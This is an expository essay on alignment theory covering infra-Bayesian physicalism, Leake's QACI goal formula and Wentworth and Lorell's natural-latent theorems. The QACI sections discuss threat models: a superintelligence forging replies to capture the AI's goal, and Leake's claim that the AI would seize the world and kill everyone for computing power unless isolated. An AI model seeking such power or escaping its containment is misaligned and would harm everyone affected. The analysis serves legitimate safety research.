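The bridge transform adds a third item, α, the set of lists consistent with the physical universe. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) illustrates α with the multiplication 7 × 9. If every list in α gives 63, the universe has run that computation, perhaps in a calculator or in somebody's head. If the lists give different answers, nothing physical depends on the result.

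Let θ assign weights to triples (y, α, x). It belongs to the transform Br(Θ) if it gives weight only to triples in which y is in α, and if

pr(χ · (s × id)θ) ∈ Θ for every function s from Γ to Γ

The expression in brackets replaces each list y with s(y). Then χ discards the triples whose new list is not in α, and pr drops α from the rest. The hypothesis must already allow the result. In other words, swapping in any other list that α permits must never contradict the agent's beliefs about physics.

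Suppose there is one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and one indicator light. The agent believes that the light is on exactly when the output is 1, so its hypothesis allows only the pairs (0, off) and (1, on). If the light is on, α cannot contain 0, because the hypothesis excludes (0, on). So α = {1}, which means that the universe runs the program. If the agent instead believes that the light is off whatever the output is, α can be {0, 1}, and the program need not be running.

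The transform also handles partial dependence. Suppose the light is on 90% of the time when the output is 1 and 30% of the time when it is 0. The two distributions overlap by 40%, so by one of Kosoy and Appel's theorems, the probability that the program isn't running is at most 40%.

A program counts as running if physics would have been different had its output been different. This criterion doesn't require anyone to choose a decoding map, so the method Sutter and colleagues used to find any algorithm in almost any network can't be applied here. But the transform gets all its information about how physics depends on programs from the hypothesis Θ, so if Θ is wrong about that dependence, the transform will give the wrong answer.

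The transform also needs infra-Bayesian uncertainty. Kosoy explained in a comment that with ordinary probabilities, the transform implies more or less that every program is always running. An agent that is certain of an output has no alternative list to swap in, so the answer to "is the universe running 2 + 2?" is always yes.

### The monotonicity problem

When the light is always off, the transform allows α = {0, 1}, but it also allows {0} and {1}, so the program might be running somewhere out of sight. Kosoy and Appel's transform can therefore show that a computation is running but never that it isn't. They accept this because a closer look at the world could always reveal some small feature that depends on the program.

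Suppose an agent plans for the worst case, and its loss is 10 if the universe runs a simulation of somebody being tortured and 0 if it doesn't. The agent can never rule out the simulation, so it assumes a loss of 10 whatever it does and has no reason to prevent the torture. A loss function works as intended only if running more computations never makes things worse. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle.

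Kosoy's example is an agent that cares only about two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Its loss must satisfy

L(neither) ≥ L(red) ≥ L(both) and L(neither) ≥ L(green) ≥ L(both)

so it can't prefer non-existence to a horrible red room. For a selfish agent of this kind, death is the worst outcome and an extra copy of itself is never bad. For an unselfish one, nothing is worse than the destruction of everything it cares about. Most people can imagine worlds that they would consider worse than nothing, as Kosoy and Appel acknowledge.

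They suggested several responses, for example that humans are not perfect physicalists, or that people should accept the odd consequences. They also thought the practical damage might be small, because an AI with a human's preferences, distorted in this way, would go wrong mainly when it had to choose between destroying everything and something even worse, and a great deal would already have gone wrong by then. About a year later, Kosoy still called monotonicity the strongest objection to the theory and said that every known solution required "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

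The 2025 post removes the requirement with mathematics it credits to Kosoy. Its conservative bridge transform starts from the possibilities in which the universe runs as few computations as the hypothesis permits. If the light is always off, the program isn't running, so an agent can have a reason to prevent a computation.

The drawback is that learning more can now add possibilities as well as remove them. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives a small example with two possible lists and one physical state. An agent that knows nothing concludes that there is no connection between computation and physics, so no program is running. If it then learns which list is correct, it concludes that the program is running. The first conclusion is much too confident for an agent that knows nothing, and it would be a dangerous mistake if the program simulated torture.

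This example also makes an older worry more pressing. Kosoy and Appel asked whether there is an objective fact about which computations the universe runs, given that the answer depends on the agent's own hypothesis. They suggested there may be, because the agent is part of the universe and so its knowledge is physically present in it. But they had no theorem showing that two agents would agree, and alignment requires an AI and its users to agree about what the goal refers to.

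### Does this settle what a diamond is?

AIXI-atomic lost its goal because the real universe contained no type-6 objects. A physicalist agent's goal refers to programs, which are the same under every theory of physics. This ends the regress in this respect, though partly by stipulation. When a reader asked how the theory identifies ontologies, Kosoy replied that it does so by "asserting" that facts about computations are the correct ontology, with methods for translating other ontologies into it.

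The designers still have to choose the diamond program. Kosoy and Appel say they could write it in classical physics or in non-relativistic quantum mechanics, and that the choice is a matter of definition. But neither theory is exactly true, so it isn't obvious that the universe runs either program. Kosoy and Appel would leave part of the program's behaviour unspecified, so that it covers what real atoms do. If the designers leave too little unspecified, the universe may contain nothing that counts as diamond, as happened to AIXI-atomic, and if they leave too much, other things may count as well. One commenter asked what evidence there was that incomplete models could turn a rough theory of physics into a loss function. Kosoy and Appel also left theories that involve chance as an open problem.

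They thought human preferences were not very different, because a loss function could refer to a "theory of people" implicit in the human brain. Nobody has written that theory down, and finding it inside a brain is another instance of the pointers problem.

Much of the early criticism was that few people could follow the mathematics. One reader who wanted to understand the theory reported being "very very confused" by it. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which extends the theory to quantum physics, calls it "still somewhat tentative". Research continued in 2025 with the conservative transform and a paper on infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory, which Kosoy announced that April. ALTER (2025), an Israeli organization that supports the work, reported that Kosoy's team had become a separate organization with new funding. It is less clear how much of the team's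 effort since then has gone into physicalism. As of April 2025, the largest gap was that nobody had proved that a physicalist agent can learn.

### Pointing at a file

In 2022 Tamsin Leake proposed pointing at something much simpler than a diamond, namely a file on a computer. Orthogonal, the organization where Leake formalized the idea in 2023, considers maximizing diamonds a harder problem than alignment, because it requires a definition of diamond that survives changes of ontology. A file is a string of bits, and a copy of it can be part of the mathematics. The plan is called QACI, for "question-answer counterfactual interval". Leake, in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, describes it roughly as follows:

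1. People generate a large random file, q, and somebody looks at it at once. If it is noise, as it will be in reality, there is nothing to answer. If it contained a question, that person would spend about a week on it and save a reply.
2. They also save two files that identify our world, for example copies of Wikipedia, one before q and one after it but before anyone starts the AI.
3. A formula adds up contributions from every possible universe, each represented as a computation that runs forward from an initial state. Within each universe, it covers the places where those files occur.
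4. At each such place, the formula replaces q with a request for a good way of scoring the AI's possible actions, and refers to what the person would have replied.
5. The reply is itself mathematics, and gives each action a score between 0 and 1. It may also put further questions to the same person, so that each week's work builds on the last.
6. The AI outputs one action with as high an average score as it can find, and stops.

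The AI can't improve its score by deceiving or pressuring the person, because the formula refers to what that person would have written before the AI existed. This fits the recommendation on Arbital that what a goal refers to should count as a fact about the past.

Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, define a location by two programs. The program f splits a state of the universe, ω, into the file b and everything else, τ. The program g puts a state back together. They must satisfy

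f(g(b″, τ)) = (b″, τ) for every file b″ of the same length

so that anyone who inserts a different file and then looks for it will find it. Apart from some bookkeeping, the weight of a location is

K(f, g) · δ(ω) · average over b′ of S(ω, g(b′, τ)) / T

K is larger for simpler pairs of programs, and δ is larger for states that come sooner. S measures how much history the original and altered states share, and T is the time that f and g take to run. K is needed because an elaborate enough f could "find" any file anywhere by containing a copy of it. The reply must also carry a signature of 2³¹ bits, or about 270 megabytes, so a program that contained a copy would get almost no weight.

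The programs f and g can satisfy the condition and still change more than the file. Suppose the universe consists of two bits, the file b and a bit c that records whether the person is at the desk. The natural f returns b as the file and c as the rest. Another f returns b as the file and b ⊕ c as the rest, and its g recovers c by applying ⊕ again. This pair also satisfies the condition, but using it to change the file flips c, which moves the person to or from the desk. Leake concedes that the condition leaves the programs a lot of freedom, "perhaps too much", and relies on the weights to favour the natural pair.

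### How a wrong location could win

Some wrong locations are accidents, such as the one that moves the person. Leake hopes that their effects will average out, and because the scores lie between 0 and 1, there is a limit to the harm they can do. Let w be the share of the total weight on wrong locations, u the average score from the right ones and v the average from the wrong ones. If the AI picks the action with the highest value of (1 − w)u + wv, the loss in u is at most

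w / (1 − w)

The bound on the loss is about 0.05 when wrong locations hold 5% of the weight, and rises to 1, which guarantees nothing, when they hold half. Even a loss of 0.05 could be serious if a good future and a bad one had similar scores in the person's reply.

An adversary would try to increase w. A superintelligence that wanted to control the AI could fill its part of the universe with forged replies that were easier to find than the real one. Leake and Persson's main defence is to count only the earliest matching states, since the person should reply before any such system exists. The second defence, the signature, depends on a function that is supposed to take too much computation to evaluate inside f, g or the AI, but Leake and Persson specify what this function must do without constructing one. They also assume that the files from step 2 identify our world uniquely enough.

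Leake's open problems include two attacks that might get past these defences. In the first, someone in the altered history could start a dangerous AI during the week in which the person is writing. The second uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which a quantum random number generator produces every possible file, each in some branch of the universe. Aliens could then produce our files without having seen them, and Leake does not know whether this would let them capture the location.

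The most common criticism was about computing power. *To MIRI-style folk, you can't simulate the universe from the beginning* argues that chaos makes it impossible for anything inside the universe to reconstruct its history exactly. Leake replied that the AI only needs good guesses, just as people can guess what a neighbour was probably thinking yesterday without scanning their brain. The critic then accepted that the plan did not fail for the reason the post gave, but still doubted that anyone could recover fine details of the past. *The formal goal is a pointer* defends QACI similarly, arguing that the formula only has to point to human values and that the AI can work out what they are.

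This reply is right about what the formula means, but an AI that relies on guesses may pick an action whose score it has overestimated, as in the earlier example with 100 ambiguous options. The formula still has a correct value, and an AI that really pursues that value has a reason to correct its mistakes instead of exploiting them.

Another commenter objected that the AI would probably have to be strongly superintelligent before the plan worked, and preferred a system whose abilities people could increase gradually. QACI seems to have had no published follow-up in 2025 or 2026. This is only weak evidence that work has stopped, because Leake asked people to share ideas about building the AI itself only in private.

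### The computer that runs the formula

Both proposals assume some things about the agent's hardware. A physicalist agent needs access to its own source code, a trustworthy computer and an uncorrupted memory. Kosoy and Appel formalize part of this by making their agent responsible for what it does based on a memory only if the universe has actually run the agent through every earlier stage of that memory. But they add that an agent can't learn unless it trusts its memory, and the 2025 post still lists an uncorrupted memory among the assumptions behind any formal guarantee.

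The gap is wider in QACI because the formula scores only the AI's official output. Leake says that the AI would, if it could, take over the world and kill everyone to get more computing power for its calculation. People would therefore have to isolate it so that it could not affect anything through flaws in its software or hardware. Wentworth's engineers faced the same task with their radio noise, except that here the adversary is inside the device.

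## When can one model's concepts be translated into another's?

Natural latents would end the regress of links because every adequate world model has to contain them in some form. If "temperature" or "tree" were a natural latent, designers who defined a goal using their own concept would know that the AI's model contained a counterpart, and that any better model the AI learned later would too.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves theorems that give conditions under which one agent can be certain that its latent is a function of another agent's latents, even if it knows almost nothing about what those latents are. The paper treats this as an exception to Quine's underdetermination argument, which it accepts in general. That argument seems to rule out translation because two models can make the same predictions with completely different internal latents.

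### Two agents who make the same predictions

Alice and Bob have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models contain two observables, X₁ and X₂, which might be measurements from two places or at two times. Alice explains them with a latent Λᴬ and Bob with a latent Λᴮ. The latents may look nothing alike, but the agents give the same probability to every pair of observations:

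P(x₁, x₂ | Alice's model) = P(x₁, x₂ | Bob's model)

A latent Λ *mediates* between the observables if they are independent for anyone who knows its value:

P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) · P(x₂ | λ)

All the information that X₁ carries about X₂ then goes through Λ, and the conditional mutual information I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) is zero. A latent is *redundant* if each observable is enough by itself to work out its value, so that for some functions f₁ and f₂

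Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

In terms of entropy, H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both zero. A latent is natural if it both mediates and is redundant.

The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Let X₁ and X₂ be the positions and velocities of all the molecules in two small regions some distance apart. Each region contains enough molecules to give a very precise estimate of the temperature, and the two estimates practically always agree, so temperature is redundant. Because the molecules move chaotically, the details of one region provide almost no further information about the other once we know the temperature, so temperature also mediates.

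Many other latents have only one of these properties. A complete list of the molecules in the first region mediates because it contains everything that region could reveal about the second, but nobody could work it out from the second region. Whether the gas is warmer than 20 °C is redundant, but it does not mediate, since the regions still share the exact temperature.

### Why a mediator determines every redundant latent

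The main theorem states that any mediating latent M determines any redundant latent R over the same observables. The exact case has a short proof by contradiction. Suppose that some value m of M leaves two values of R possible, r and r′.

1. Since R = f₁(X₁), some x₁ that is possible given m has f₁(x₁) = r.
2. Since R = f₂(X₂) as well, some x₂ that is possible given m has f₂(x₂) = r′.
3. M mediates, so the probability of seeing x₁ and x₂ together, given m, is P(x₁ | m) · P(x₂ | m), which is greater than zero.
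4. For this pair f₁ gives r and f₂ gives r′, but redundancy requires them always to agree.

Suppose Bob's latents for the gas left open whether its temperature was 20 °C or 30 °C. The two regions are independent given his latents, so Bob would have to assign some probability to one region being at 20 °C and the other at 30 °C. But Bob makes the same predictions as Alice, who assigns that no probability. Bob's latents must therefore determine the temperature, whatever else they describe.

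Real latents meet the conditions only approximately, so the theorem is useful only if small errors in the conditions lead to small errors in the result. Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a shorter algebraic proof. The algebra can start by splitting the uncertainty about R that remains for someone who knows M:

H(R | M) = I(R; X₁ | M) + H(R | M, X₁)

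The last term is at most H(R | X₁), because extra knowledge never increases average uncertainty. For the other term, adding X₂ can only increase the information, so

I(R; X₁ | M) ≤ I(R, X₂; X₁ | M) = I(X₁; X₂ | M) + I(R; X₁ | M, X₂)

and the final term here is at most H(R | X₂). Together these give

H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂)

The right side is M's mediation error plus R's two redundancy errors. If all three are small, M almost determines R.

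The algebra puts both latents in one joint distribution, although each belongs to a different agent's model. For readers who doubt this step, *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* notes that nearly the same steps work for individual observations, with Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object) in place of entropy.

### Why no weaker condition would do

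Alice wants a guarantee that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ for every mediating latent Λᴮ that Bob might use. She has this guarantee if Λᴬ is a natural latent, because natural latents are redundant and, by the theorem, any mediating latent Bob uses then determines Λᴬ.

These conditions are also necessary. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. It mediates trivially because, given X₁, X₁ is constant and therefore independent of X₂. If the guarantee covers this choice, Λᴬ must be a function of X₁. Bob could equally use X₂, so Λᴬ must also be a function of X₂. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition. Since Λᴬ mediates by assumption, it must be a natural latent.

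A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, meaning that every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant latent, meaning that it determines every other redundant latent. Wentworth and Lorell take this as an informal reason to expect different learners to converge. A system that has to predict one observable from another through a narrow channel will tend to keep only the smallest mediator, and a system that can't rely on any single input will tend to track information that every input contains.

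If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent determines the other, so they are the same variable with different names for its values. The observations also determine which of Alice's names matches which of Bob's. De Blanc's method could reverse a goal in the two-state example because every state produced the same observations. A latent that is independent of the observables can't be redundant unless it is constant, so the theorem gives no guarantee in that case.

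The proof of necessity also shows that the guarantee may be weak. Suppose X₁ is a photograph and Bob's latent is all of its pixels. The "translation" of Alice's concept is then whatever Alice does to recognize the thing in the photograph, and Bob need not have anything resembling the concept. Sutter and colleagues assumed that different inputs always produce different activations in a network, which makes every concept that the input determines trivially a function of the activations. The theorem doesn't limit how complicated the function is, or identify which of Bob's variables it uses. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents who want to communicate "still need to do the hard work" of finding out which words refer to which natural latents.

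### Two thousand coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the approximate theorem with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times (batch X₁) and records the median, which is the side that came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips (batch X₂).

The bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent given the bias. The median of the first batch is almost redundant, because Carol can compute it exactly from the first batch and nearly always infer it from the second. She is unsure only if the coin is close to fair. She can estimate the bias from a thousand flips to within about 0.03 either way, so she is unsure for about 6% of the possible biases. She lacks roughly one bit in those cases, so she should lack about 0.06 bits on average, and the exact calculation gives 0.058.

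If we count this error for both redundancy conditions, the theorem implies that someone who knows the bias is uncertain about the median by at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave halving this bound as an exercise. The inequality above halves it directly, because the first batch determines its own median and contributes no error, so the bound is 0 + 0 + 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.041 bits. Someone who guessed the median from the exact bias would be wrong about 1.3% of the time.

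This example has a mediator, the bias, and a redundant latent, the median, but neither is a good natural latent in the paper's sense. The bias accounts for all of the roughly 3.9 bits of information that the two batches share, but no finite number of flips determines it exactly. The median accounts for only about 0.94 of those bits.

Grouping the flips into batches is essential because a single flip gives very little information about the coin. The proven error bound also grows with the number of observables, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend combining them into a few large groups.

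### What the agents must already share

The guarantee assumes that Alice and Bob agree exactly about the probabilities of the observables, that they divide the observables into X₁ and X₂ in the same way, and that each has a latent that mediates between the two parts.

How variables are grouped can change which latents are natural. Suppose sensors 1 and 2 both show a random bit a, while sensors 3 and 4 both show an independent random bit b. If Alice compares sensors 1 and 3 with sensors 2 and 4, each group determines both a and b, so the pair (a, b) is a natural latent. If Bob compares sensors 1 and 2 with sensors 3 and 4, the groups are independent, and the only redundant latent is a constant. Alice and Bob therefore find different concepts even though they agree about every probability. Separation in space or time often suggests a grouping, but the mathematical definition doesn't specify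 which one to use.

Mediation is easier to achieve, because Bob can treat all the latents in his model as one large latent. If X₁ and X₂ are still partly dependent given that latent, the bound grows by the remaining dependence, measured in bits. The drawback is that the translation may then depend on Bob's whole model.

The theorem applies to ontology shifts because the agents have to agree only about X₁ and X₂. If an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a new theory has latents that explain all the dependence between those parts, then every natural latent of the old theory over those parts is a function of the new theory's latents. The concept of temperature could survive the abandonment of caloric theory in this way, since any theory that explains why two thermometers in the same bath give the same reading has to determine that reading. But the guarantee covers only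 the observations that the theories have in common. Newton's mass has a counterpart in relativity for the behavior of slow objects, but rest mass and relativistic mass both qualify as that counterpart.

A commenter on the online version of *Natural Latents* describes how people might use the theorem with an AI. Suppose people and the AI start with the same predictions about some future observations, the human concept is redundant over those observations, and the AI's latent mediates between them. The AI could make the observations, and people could then in principle estimate their own concept from the AI's latent without seeing the observations. This would do the job of the reporter in the vault example. The commenter adds that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining. For example, a good enough fake diamond looks the same on every camera, so "The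 diamond is in the vault" is not redundant over the cameras' videos, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that people could estimate it from the AI's latent. It might be redundant over a wider set of observables, for example if inspectors also weighed and scratched the stone.

### When natural latents exist

The theorems apply only if a natural latent exists, and many pairs of observables don't have one. An exact natural latent requires the possible pairs (x₁, x₂) to fall into separate blocks. Each value of X₁ and each value of X₂ occurs in only one block, and the observables are independent within each block. The block's label is then the natural latent.

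*Two Classical Answers to “What do Two Variables Share?”* (June 2026) connects this condition to two older measures of what a pair of variables has in common. Peter Gács and János Körner introduced one of them in 1973. The documentation for dit, a software package for information theory, explains it as a game in which isolated players each see one variable and must all write down the same symbol. The Gács–Körner common information K is the largest entropy their symbols can have if they never disagree:

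K(X₁; X₂) = max H(V), where V = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

This is the entropy of the largest redundant latent. Aaron Wyner's measure, from 1975, is the amount of information a latent needs if it is to mediate exactly:

C(X₁; X₂) = min I(X₁, X₂; W), where X₁ and X₂ are independent given W

Mutual information always lies between the two, so K ≤ I ≤ C. An exact natural latent exists only if all three are equal, because it has to be both the largest redundant latent and the smallest mediator.

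| Observables | K (bits) | I (bits) | C (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random bit and a perfect copy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A random bit and a copy that is wrong 10% of the time | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |
| Two normally distributed measurements with correlation 0.8 | 0 | 0.737 | 1.585 |

Very little noise separates the measures. If a copied bit is replaced by a random one just 1% of the time, mutual information falls only from 1 to 0.955 bits, but K drops from 1 to 0, because every combination of values is now possible and the players can no longer be certain of agreeing. For the copy that is wrong 10% of the time, Wyner's best mediator is a hidden random bit, and each observable is a copy of it with an error rate of about 5.3%. This mediator takes 0.873 bits to account for 0.531 bits of shared information, because neither observable determines the hidden bit.

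The post's author gives a less abstract example in the comments. Alice and Bob watch a room through different cameras, and Alice sees the front of an elephant while Bob sees its back. Each can infer a lot about the other's picture, so mutual information is high. But many different pictures on Bob's screen are compatible with Alice's, so no informative description is certain to match, and K is zero. A latent that explained all the agreement between the pictures would have to specify the elephant's exact position, including details that neither camera shows.

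### How small the errors can be

Since exact natural latents are so fragile, the practical question is how close a latent can come. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (July 2026) answers it for normally distributed observables. The post uses a more forgiving measure of redundancy error than Wentworth and Lorell do. Instead of all the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing X₁, it counts only the part that X₂ would resolve:

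r₁ = I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) and r₂ = I(Λ; X₁ | X₂)

These errors are never larger than H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂), so any lower limit on them also applies to the stricter measure. With m = I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) as the mediation error, the chain rule for information gives

I(Λ; X₁, X₂) = I(Λ; X₂) + r₂

I(X₁; X₂) + r₁ = I(Λ; X₂) + m

The second line expresses in two ways what Λ and X₁ together reveal about X₂. Eliminating I(Λ; X₂) leads to a rule that holds for every latent and every distribution:

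r₁ + r₂ = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + m

A latent that mediates exactly has m = 0 and carries at least C bits, so its redundancy errors add up to at least C − I. For two normally distributed measurements with correlation ρ, this lower bound is log₂(1 + ρ), or half that per observable. The bound per observable rises towards half a bit as the measurements become more alike, then drops to zero when they are identical.

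Tolerating a little mediation error reduces the redundancy error considerably. Let τ be the correlation that remains between the measurements for someone who knows the latent. The smallest possible redundancy error per observable is then

½ log₂((1 + ρ) / (1 + τ))

at a mediation error of −½ log₂(1 − τ²). With ρ = 0.8, exact mediation costs 0.424 bits per observable. Leaving 0.05 bits of the agreement unexplained lowers this to about 0.26. The latent with the best balance has errors of about 0.16 bits on both conditions, and the corresponding figure approaches 0.21 bits as ρ approaches 1.

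The half-bit limit also appears in the coin example when the latent is the coin's bias. The second batch doubles Carol's data, which roughly halves the variance of her estimate. Halving the variance gives her half a bit of information about the bias, however much data she already had, so more data will never make the bias an exact natural latent.

This matters less for concepts that carry a lot of information. With a million flips per batch, the batches share about 8.9 bits, and the half bit affects only the last decimal places of the bias. For temperature, the error would be negligible. It matters more for a concept with only a few possible values. At ρ = 0.5, the measurements share 0.21 bits, and full mediation forces an error of 0.29 bits on each. Two minds that observe little in common may therefore share no useful concept about that part of the world, even if both reason perfectly.

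### A failed proof and its replacement

The more forgiving errors r₁ and r₂ belong to an older version of the theory, which Wentworth and Lorell call *stochastic*. A stochastic natural latent mediates between the observables, and once somebody has seen one observable, the other adds nothing about the latent. But the observables need not reveal the latent's value. One reader gives the example of a temperature that determines both whether a mirror fogs up and whether a person has goose pimples. Someone who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the person's skin, but still doesn't know the temperature. Each observable does reveal a *deterministic* natural latent, as in the definition above. In this example, that latent would be whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs, provided that goose pimples appear over about the same range.

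Stochastic natural latents can contain any amount of irrelevant noise. For example, appending an unrelated dice roll to a stochastic natural latent produces another stochastic natural latent. This made the theorems messier, and Wentworth and Lorell wanted to show that they could drop the stochastic version without losing anything. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof that wherever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with comparable errors.

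They published their own proof that August, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. It first replaces the latent with a random draw that depends only on X₂. Among latents of this kind, it then picks one for which reducing any remaining error would increase another. Finally, it merges all values of that latent that lead to the same prediction about X₁. The resulting latent is an exact function of X₂ and an approximate function of X₁.

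The opening step relied on a lemma from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which states that the random draw adds little error to the other redundancy condition. In October 2025 Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed Wentworth and Lorell that the lemma was wrong. Lorell then proved a similar lemma in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, but for a different measure of error from the one the rest of the theory uses. An update to the online version of *Natural Latents* reported a "fatal flaw" and called the problem open again.

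It stayed open until 11 August 2026, when a new proof appeared, which an edit note on the original post now announces. The theorems about translation never depended on the failed lemma, because the September 2025 paper assumes deterministic latents. But the new proof makes those theorems apply more widely. Researchers can test for stochastic natural latents in data fairly easily by looking for three variables each of which mediates between the other two. Wherever they find such a latent, they now know that a deterministic natural latent with comparable errors also exists.

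### Agents who almost agree

The theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob agree exactly about the observables. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (June 2024) shows that their natural latents may not be similar even if their predictions differ only slightly.

The counterexample is a channel that takes in a million random bits, X₁, and outputs a million bits, X₂. If the channel works, X₂ = X₁. If it is broken, X₂ is random and independent of X₁. Alice is almost sure it works and Bob is almost sure it is broken, with each assigning probability 2⁻⁵⁰ to the other's theory.

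The distance between two distributions is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which de Blanc also used. If the channel works, the output matches the input, and Alice gives any particular matching pair about 2⁵⁰ times the probability Bob does. If it is broken, the output almost certainly doesn't match, and Bob gives the mismatched pair about 2⁵⁰ times the probability Alice does. The divergence is therefore about log₂ 2⁵⁰ = 50 bits in both directions.

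For Alice, the whole message X₁ is very nearly a natural latent. It mediates exactly, and the input reveals it exactly. The output fails to reveal it only if the channel is broken, so the remaining error is about

2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000 ≈ 10⁻⁹ bits

For Bob, an empty latent is just as good. It is trivially redundant, and it leaves unexplained only the dependence that arises if the channel works, which is again about 10⁻⁹ bits. Each latent is almost perfect by its owner's standards, yet one contains a million bits about the message and the other contains none. With a longer message and a smaller doubt, the errors can become arbitrarily small while the gap between the latents grows exponentially relative to the gap between the distributions.

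Fifty bits is small next to a million, but it represents an enormous difference of opinion. A little evidence can still reverse it. If Bob compares the first 60 bits of the input and output and finds that they all match, his odds go from 2⁵⁰ to 1 against a working channel to about 1,000 to 1 in favour.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* considers several repairs. One is to replace the Kullback–Leibler divergence with another measure of distance between distributions, since Alice's and Bob's beliefs are intuitively far apart. But the Kullback–Leibler divergence fits the rest of the theory and its intended links with thermodynamics. Another repair is to assume a single true distribution and require both agents to look for latents that are, as far as they can tell, natural under that distribution.

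The repair with the most mathematical support adds a requirement to the latents. It uses the construction in *Calculating natural latents via resampling*, which draws a new value for each observable based on the others and treats the new values as the latent. In the channel, Alice's version of this latent nearly always contains the message and very occasionally contains noise, and Bob's is the reverse. They still disagree about how often the latent contains the message, but they agree, to within about 100 bits on average, on what each value of the latent implies about X₁ and X₂. An addition from July 2024 proves a similar result for any two distributions. The bound grows with the number of observables, which the post calls mediocre, though this matters less for people who group the observables into two or three.

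One commenter doubted that there was anything to repair. Suppose neuroscientists have two competing theories of how to predict brain activity, and a short paper describes an experiment that decides between them. The paper contains far less information than a brain, but its readers should start describing the brain using different variables. Another commenter expected sudden changes like this at some points, similar to phase changes in matter, and would only want them to be rare. Likewise, if the channel turns out to work, Bob ought to acquire the concept of "the message", and it would be strange if a theory of concepts prevented it.

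That explains why concepts should be able to change, but designers still need to know what the AI's concepts refer to at any given time. Another suggestion from the discussion seems more useful for this. People who are unsure between two incompatible theories usually keep a separate ontology for each and assign probabilities to the theories, rather than blending them into one ontology. If Alice and Bob did the same, they would have identical natural latents within each theory and disagree only about which theory is true, so their concepts would translate exactly. This is easy here because the example was built from two separate theories. A trained network's uncertainty isn't already divided this way, so someone would first have to find the division.

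The problem also affects the plan to send an AI to make observations on people's behalf. The commenter who proposed it was told that the theorem isn't robust to approximate agreement, and that the kind of updates the AI would make are likely to run into this weakness. The reply mentioned a version of natural latents based on Solomonoff induction, which predicts by weighing every possible program, as a way around the problem "to some extent".

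## Do different systems learn the same abstractions?

The translation theorems apply to agents whose models contain natural latents. Whether people, trained networks and other minds use such concepts is an empirical question. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that they do.

### The hypothesis

In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth states the hypothesis in three parts: many kinds of mind that face selection pressure in our world will arrive at roughly the same abstractions, these are mostly the abstractions that people use, and they come mostly from information that stays relevant at a distance.

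This combines a claim about the world with a claim about learners. The first is that the world has good low-dimensional summaries, meaning that a few numbers about one region contain nearly everything that helps predict distant regions. The second is that many kinds of learner find those summaries. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a May 2026 essay, separates the two claims because evidence that learners agree need not be evidence about the structure of the world.

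Wentworth's mathematics mostly supports the first claim. Physical influences travel through neighbouring places, so information about one place has to pass through everything in between, and by the data processing inequality no step can add to it. Wentworth's "telephone theorem" states that over long enough distances, only information that each step passes on perfectly survives. If 100 people relay one bit and each gets it wrong 1% of the time, the last person's bit carries only about 0.013 bits of information about the original. When the interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked which agents would use the abstractions that survive, Wentworth replied that the mathematics did not address this yet.

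As evidence for the second claim, Wentworth points to how children learn words. Suppose an image has a million bits. There are then 2^1,000,000 possible images, and a rule for "apple" either includes or excludes each one, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules. Each labelled image rules out half of the remaining rules, so a learner with no preference among rules would need about 2^1,000,000 examples, but a small child needs one or two. Children must therefore start with strong expectations about what sorts of things have names, and natural abstractions would explain why their expectations match their parents'.

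The argument shows that children don't choose among all possible rules. It is weaker evidence about other minds, because children and parents have similar brains and senses, which could give them matching expectations even if the world favoured no particular concepts.

Neural networks are a better test. Wentworth predicts that researchers with the right mathematics will find natural abstractions inside them. As suggestive evidence, Filan mentioned that image classifiers can memorize random labels for images of pure noise but take longer to do so than to learn real images. Wentworth conceded that good performance alone would not guarantee familiar concepts, since a system could encrypt its inputs, do all its work on the encrypted data and decrypt the answers. The hope is that training favours solutions that keep working when the data or the network change slightly, and that such solutions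 use natural abstractions.

### Networks that see and networks that read

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) presents the best-known evidence from neural networks. It proposes that networks with different tasks, training data and even kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's ideal forms.

A network turns each input into a list of numbers called an embedding. The numbers from two networks are not directly comparable, but researchers can check whether both networks place the same inputs close together. Let A(i) be the set of the k inputs that one network places nearest to input i, and B(i) the same for the other network. The *mutual nearest-neighbour score* is the average over all n inputs of

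|A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

It is 1 if the networks agree about every neighbourhood, and about k/n if they are unrelated.

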